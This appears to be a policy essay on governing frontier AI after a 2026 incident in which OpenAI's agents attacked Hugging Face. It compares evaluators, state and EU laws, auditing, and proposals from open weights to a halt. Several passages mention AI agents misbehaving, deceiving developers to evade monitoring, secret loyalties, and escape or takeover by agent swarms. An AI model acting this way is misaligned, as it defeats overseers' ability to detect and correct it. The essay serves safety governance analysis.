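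Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester can't learn about those by questioning the model. The same objection applies to the US executive order of 2 June 2026 on pre-release screening, because the most important model in the attack was for internal use only and a check just before release might never have reached it.

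In September Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September the leaders of both companies and several others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. CNBC reported that President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them police themselves.

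Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because they can examine safety evidence that it can't publish without helping attackers or competitors, and can then publish their conclusions.

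OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

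OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that it refused.

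Critics objected most to the limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

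Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He seems to be right, and the shortfall could be important. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in May and early July, but the people in charge didn't connect the events. An evaluator who had the models and training data but couldn't read the staff's messages might have missed the connection too.

Embedded evaluators mainly reduce the danger of accidents. Those at OpenAI will study models that undermine their developer, which is a different danger from a developer using its models against everyone else. A chief executive who had ordered that a secret loyalty be built into a model could narrow the evaluators' task or end the programme. Evaluators inside a company also learn little about what a government does with a model it runs on its own computers.

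### When the company pays its auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines. Goodfire raises a similar question, since Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though he also reports that Goodfire refused, which counts in its favour.

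Financial auditing is a cautionary example. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but a public board now inspects the auditors' work.

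Anthropic accepts part of this principle, since it has written that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. The fees it pays may also be too small to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on them. A small evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be in a weaker position. Nonprofit evaluators can use their own money, but then they need donors, and the number of models to examine keeps growing. A compulsory levy on all large developers, paid to a public body that chose the evaluators, would solve more of the problem than asking each company to behave well. But it would also give that body influence over what the evaluators look for, so the levy would help least when the government itself was suspected of wrongdoing.

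### What the laws require before release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders, while the law requires little disclosure about internal use. Three American states have started to change this.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
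| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties on internal use | A published safety framework and confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | A framework that covers internal use, and periodic risk summaries | Risk assessment during development and protection of unreleased weights |
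| Outside checks | None required | None required | A yearly audit from 2028 | External evaluation in most cases, before a model goes on the market |

The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write a framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how it handles a model that gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders. The developer must follow this framework, but it chooses what to write and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

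The public can read the framework but not the summaries of internal risks, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that made these assessments confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly.

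New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the act's main duties apply to a company. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Only the European penalty is large enough to influence a decision about a major model.

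The state laws make companies consider accidents within the company, but do much less about leaders who deliberately misuse a model. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. If a chief executive personally directs an obedient model to help with a coup, that may not fit any of these descriptions.

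### Reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In both states, loss of control of a model counts as such an incident if it kills or injures somebody. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have done either. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

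California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used more general laws instead. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that its failure to secure and monitor its tests was a public nuisance and breached the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified.

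California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also seeks $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If he wins, a court could impose safeguards on internal testing without a new statute. But he sued four months after the Hugging Face hack, and a case like this could take years.

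California's whistleblower rules are stronger than its fines. A developer may not punish an employee whose job is to deal with safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must normally share these reports with their directors and officers every quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses.

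An engineer in another department who noticed a strange order from the chief executive would not get these special protections, though California's general whistleblower law might help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel and lets employees use a state hotline.

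Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance and internal controls. The auditor must report any failure to comply and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits should expose a company that ignores its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass. OpenAI also expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so there could already be fewer human staff to help an auditor when the audits begin.

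The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and to tell regulators how they have used it to build or test other models. The main report is due when the company puts the model on the European market, so a company that keeps a model for itself may never have to file one.

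### Why the power to block a model is also a bargaining tool

These laws mostly punish a developer after it breaks a rule. A licence would be stronger, because a regulator could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, but it would also give the regulator power over the company. If a new model would earn a hypothetical $50 million a day, an official who delayed it for 60 days by asking for more tests would cost the company $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum fine, without finding that it had done anything wrong.

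Even without a threat, the company would then have a strong reason to please the official on unrelated matters, such as which agencies get early access or what limits apply to military use. The export order of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can take a model off the market, although nobody has established that officials were seeking leverage over Anthropic.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing down the test a model has to pass, setting a deadline for the decision and letting a court review it quickly. They can also keep the agency that approves models separate from the agencies that want to use them. Courts are an imperfect check because judges often defer to the executive on national security. The Washington appeals court did so when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

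A regulator may also become too friendly with the companies, especially if its officials hope to work for them later. New York's new AI office will charge large developers for its running costs. This resembles the conflict of interest in Anthropic paying Accenture, but is less serious because the law sets the charge and a developer can't switch to a more lenient office. Lack of expertise is probably a harder problem, because an office that can't test a model itself has to rely on what the developer tells it, and developers can usually pay experts much more.

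### Rules for governments themselves

The state laws barely restrict the federal government. California and New York exclude its lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Rules against misuse by the government itself have to come from its own legislature and courts.

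Forethought would restrict government AI to legitimate state functions and forbid its use for partisan ends. A tax office could use a model to find suspicious returns, but not to look for offences by people on a list of the president's critics. A surveillance law could add specific limits, such as requiring a warrant before an agency combines a citizen's location, purchases and messages into one profile.

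For military AI, Forethought's central rule is that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, and judges could have a veto. These checks would slow an army's response to an attack. A legislature could apply the strictest version only to operations inside the country, where a coup would take place and the army rarely needs to act within seconds. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it is department policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

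Secret programmes are harder to supervise. From 2006 a US court that meets in secret repeatedly allowed the NSA to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The court normally heard only the government's side. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme but could not discuss it publicly. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it, which started the public debate that ended the programme in 2015, months after an appeals court ruled it unlawful.

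An AI system could make such oversight somewhat easier if it kept a log that the agency couldn't alter. The legislature's inspectors could then sample officials' requests to the system instead of relying on the agency's summary. They would need security clearances and enough technical skill to understand the records, and Forethought wants legislatures to build that skill before they need it. A president whose party controls the legislature might still block an investigation, which is a reason to give members of every major party the right to see the logs.

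Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't affect all the AI an army uses. The suppliers have to build their systems independently as well as have separate owners. If three drone makers all use the same developer's AI to design their software, a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all of their drones.

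Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but can also make it easier for the state to ignore a company's objections, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

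## Changing who holds the models, or whether anyone does

Rules like these leave a dangerous model with its current holders and try to control them. Other proposals would give the model to everyone, to one government, to several governments together, or to nobody. Each would change the risks of misuse by outsiders, misuse by holders, theft and loss of control, compared with the situation in 2026, when a few competing companies have the most capable models.

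### Publishing the weights

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because people will get all their information through AI, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Open weights are a good remedy because a newspaper or political party could run its own chatbot on a modest number of chips.

Published weights are a much weaker remedy for military or economic dominance. Suppose a company has a million chips, a university has a thousand, and each chip can run ten copies of a model. With the same weights, the company can run 10 million copies and the university 10,000. The university has more than enough to write an exploit, but the company can staff a ministry or run a huge research programme to build its next model. Publishing the weights would therefore spread abilities that need few copies, including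 many kinds of attack, but not those that need millions, which a would-be ruler would probably want most.

To keep up, the public would also need each new model as soon as its developer had it. A company that had to give away every model immediately would struggle to recover the billions it spends on training. The usual dispute is about whether developers may publish their models, not whether they must. Willison notes that Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

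If developers published their best models, thieves would have no reason to steal them. But criminals could use the models immediately, instead of waiting months for an open equivalent, and agents could escape from thousands of badly monitored computers. More researchers would study the models' faults, although they would still lack the developers' training records.

### A research commons

Konwinski wants to create a new holder, a research commons with its own large computers, leading scientists from many institutions and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares the commons with the early internet. Telephone and computing companies had every incentive to close the internet, but people like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission.

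The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a few companies came to dominate the internet even though its protocols cost almost nothing to copy. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, though he hopes that scarcity would lead it to methods they overlook. A commons could not counterbalance a company with a thousand times as many chips, but it could employ people who understand the most capable models and don't depend on a developer for their pay. Auditors and regulators badly need such people, who would help detect misuse by those who hold the models and help even more with research on loss of control.

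The commons would also be another place from which weights could be stolen. A laboratory that lets hundreds of visiting scientists handle the weights would find it hard to guard against a disloyal one. It could keep the weights in a single secure centre and let most scientists use the model remotely, but then its managers would have to decide who gets access, a power Konwinski objects to companies having. He doesn't say whether the commons would publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

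### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He said that start-ups can't protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. He also thought it would be reckless to let company heads command something as powerful as superintelligence, when a democratic government has courts, elections and a tested chain of command. He added that a single project with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, which companies a few months apart could hardly do.

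OpenAI's slowness to notice the attack on Hugging Face supports some of this, as does RAND's doubt that companies can reach the highest level of security alone.

Nationalisation also appeals to people who distrust the companies for other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Because Anthropic wants regulators to block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, he accuses it of accepting models that kill or seriously injure up to that many. This is unfair, since proposing a threshold for government action doesn't mean accepting the harm below it. But voters may reasonably ask why a company is proposing the threshold.

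Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed nationalisation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argued that Mythos is both a weapon and a commercial product, so a country that wants to win the AI race has to spread such models through its economy quickly. Spreading them would be harder for a government project, which might not be able to employ foreign nationals, who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading developers. Taxpayers might also refuse to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on datacentres.

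Ball also rejected a licensing body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He doubted that one agency could understand every risk from such a general technology, and expected both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it. He thought such a body would be "too deep a concentration of power". He preferred national transparency rules, more government testing, and private organisations that check companies' safety claims.

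Ball's main argument against nationalisation is that it would slow America down, which people who fear the technology may see as an advantage. His objection to licensing is more relevant to the danger posed by those who hold the models, and it applies even more strongly to nationalisation, because one government would then build the models, use them and judge whether they were safe.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. That is a reason to be suspicious of these calls, but the US government did take over one of these technologies. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs and moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A joint congressional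 committee supervised the commission. Nobody used this monopoly to seize power. But the commission had to promote nuclear energy as well as regulate it, and Congress split it up in 1974 after complaints that it neglected safety.

A national AI project with a civilian head and strong supervision by both parties would be safer than one that answers only to the president. But it would still remove rival suppliers, including any that might refuse an order, as Anthropic did in February. Employees who objected would have no competitor to join.

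The project would probably protect the weights better than companies do, although thieves could find them all in one place. Outsiders would find it harder to get access. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI is uncertain, because it would end the race between American companies but might intensify the race with China.

The government could instead buy shares. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now give the federal government stakes in private companies. A minority stake wouldn't make the weights safer, and it would give the government a financial reason to go easy on a company it is supposed to restrain.

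### Sharing the models between countries

A joint laboratory would keep the advantages of a single guarded project without giving one country control of it. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, so no rival could legally get ahead and no member would need to race. Work on ordinary specialised AI could continue, and member states would share the benefits of the consortium's work.

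The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for a joint AI laboratory than CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often cite. Governments could share CERN easily because discoveries about particles have little immediate military or commercial value. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, so the plan failed. Countries setting up a joint AI laboratory would also have to decide whether the leading country hands over its models before or after everyone else accepts inspection.

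The member countries of a shared laboratory would have to check it themselves, with staff from rival countries watching one another. This would make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model, but many of the staff might be spies. The country where the computers are located could also send in soldiers to seize them. Engineers could reduce that danger by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several governments, though a few governments could then block even urgent safety work by withholding their parts of the key.

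These checks would do more to protect states from each other than to protect citizens from their own governments. If the laboratory supplied obedient AI to every member state's police, people living under a dictator would gain nothing from foreign governments having it too.

An inspection agency would be less ambitious. Companies and governments would keep their models, and inspectors would verify that they followed common rules. The agency would have no model of its own to misuse, so it would need less supervision than a laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. It regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret weapons programme, which became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed to give inspectors wider access.

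An AI agency would need similar powers to search for hidden datacentres. Inspectors who could read the weights might steal them, so the agency would do better to count chips and measure their use wherever that is enough. Rules on internal testing would make loss of control less likely, but the agency would do little to reduce misuse by outsiders unless it also regulated release.

### Spreading ownership

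Bostrom suggests a different way to share AI in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would strengthen the rules for running the companies, set safety requirements and make confiscation of the shares less likely. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it includes more people than a national project and would be easier to set up quickly than an international laboratory, because investors and courts already know how companies work.

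A foreign government whose citizens owned part of the leading developer would have a little less reason to sabotage it. But wider share ownership would spread profits much more than control. Small shareholders rarely agree, and founders often keep special voting rights. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta with a minority of its shares. Shareholders also can't use the company's unreleased models, so executives would keep their exclusive access.

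Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its S-1, the document it filed for investors, stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also thinks securities law may deter Anthropic from publishing figures on its models' progress, because investors could sue over what it left out of the filing. Rules that protect shareholders may therefore make it harder for everyone else to learn what a company has built.

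### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

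In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, though he stressed that this didn't mean halting training. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that, once evaluators were embedded in companies, developers in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments should seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now study these problems in real models.

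The main obstacle to a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground, even though each might prefer that all of them slow down. Anthropic has still slowed down a little. In late November it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These measures affect the danger from holders differently, because delaying training slows Anthropic's own progress, while pausing releases leaves Anthropic with its best models and keeps them from everyone else for longer.

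Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

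Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was building its successors. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could go on working with the previous model during each wait.

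### Common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that all developers stop at an agreed level of ability until they can monitor their models better. He would measure this level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts each next piece of a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

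The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right piece. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%.

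A numerical limit is harder to argue about than a promise to be careful, and Microsoft has already published a score on the same test. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. That later training includes reinforcement learning, to which OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. A company could therefore obey the limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

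Pachocki suggested that developers might go beyond the limit once they had something to replace today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He didn't say what the first limit would be or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also didn't say who would verify compliance, although in September he had wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*).

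A common limit would also change who holds the most capable models. While the leaders waited, slower companies would catch up, which would restore some checks on the leaders but give thieves more places to steal models from. Developers of open-weight models would catch up too, and unless the agreement restricted what they could publish, outsiders would eventually get everything below the limit, though defenders would have had longer to prepare.

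Competitors who jointly decide how fast to improve their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei wants government support for such agreements. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) opposes an antitrust exemption and would have developers devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving customers and researchers. It cites an estimate that they use less than 40% to run models for use, so the share left for other work would fall from over 60% to at most 25%. But if a company's total computing power grew to 2.4 times its current level, 25% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one.

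### Stopping

A slowdown delays when holders get more powerful models, while a halt is meant to keep them from getting such models at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, collected over 50,000 signatures for a conditional ban. That ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

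The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, bases his case partly on the danger from holders. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that no existing institution could safely be trusted to develop AGI. If the AGI were out of control, it would threaten everyone. If it were under control, it would threaten the holder's enemies, who would therefore try to steal or destroy it. He expects the race to end in one of four ways:

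- an agreement or outside force stops it;
- one side wins and stops the others;
- the racers destroy one another's ability to continue;
- several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre probably exaggerates how certain an attack would be. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union built its own rather than attack. His argument is still a strong objection to a national project, because protecting a model from criminals does not reassure a rival government that fears the model's owner.

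His remedy is to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, with a limit of 10²⁷ operations for a training run. That is ten times the threshold for the main duties in California's law. He would still allow powerful tools that are specialised or can't act by themselves.

A halt would leave existing models in place. Anthropic and OpenAI could still misuse their unreleased models, and others could still steal them. But those dangers would no longer grow with each new generation of models. Holders would never get the far more capable systems that most coup scenarios depend on, and safety researchers and software maintainers would have time to catch up.

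### Who enforces a halt

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could turn it off (Freedom Bunker). He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. His criticism applies even more to a full halt, because somebody would have to be able to stop everyone else.

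But an official who can stop a training run doesn't gain an AI that can run an army. The official can harm companies or demand favours, but courts and clear rules can limit this abuse. A halt would concentrate power far more if the government exempted its own laboratories, because it would then have the only advanced programme in the country. Any ban would therefore have to cover military and intelligence agencies too, and legislators would need a way to inspect them.

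The type of limit also affects how much power the enforcer has. Inspectors can check a cap on computing power mostly by counting chips. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which would fit the danger better but leave an agency more room for judgement. But a cap on computing power would weaken as training methods became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would need only about 3 × 10²⁵ after five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and watching more computers, and they might eventually need the surveillance that Howard feared.

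### If one state cheats

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped completely and China didn't, the American lead might be gone within a year. If China openly broke a pause, the Americans could start again, provided they had kept their chips and staff.

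Secret defection would be worse, and it has happened before: the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons for years. A state that secretly kept developing AI during a worldwide halt would be the only one with anything new, and no rival would be working on an equivalent. A halt is therefore safe only if other countries can discover a violation before the violator gets a decisive lead. They would have a good chance while training needs enormous datacentres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. That chance would shrink if self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one within weeks.

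Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed ready to agree to a slowdown, let alone a halt. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The restrictions would give American companies more room to slow down, but would also give China less reason to accept inspectors. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of the two countries inspecting each other's datacentres.

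The table compares each proposal with leaving the models to a few private companies. Every row except the last assumes that governments and companies carry out the proposal as intended.

| Proposal | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by holders | Theft | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the best models' weights | Much worse | Slightly better | Nothing left to steal | Worse |
| Research commons | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Worse | Better |
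| One national project | Better | Much worse | Probably better | Uncertain |
| Joint international laboratory | Better | Better between states, not for citizens | Uncertain | Better |
| International inspection agency | Little change | Slightly better | Slightly worse | Better |
| Open Global Investment | Little change | Little change | Slightly better | Little change |
| Waiting periods and common limits | Better at first | Slightly better | Uncertain | Better |
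| Halt that every state obeys | Stops growing | Stops growing | Stops growing | Much better |
| Halt that one state secretly breaks | Better at first | Much worse | Uncertain | Worse than an honest halt |
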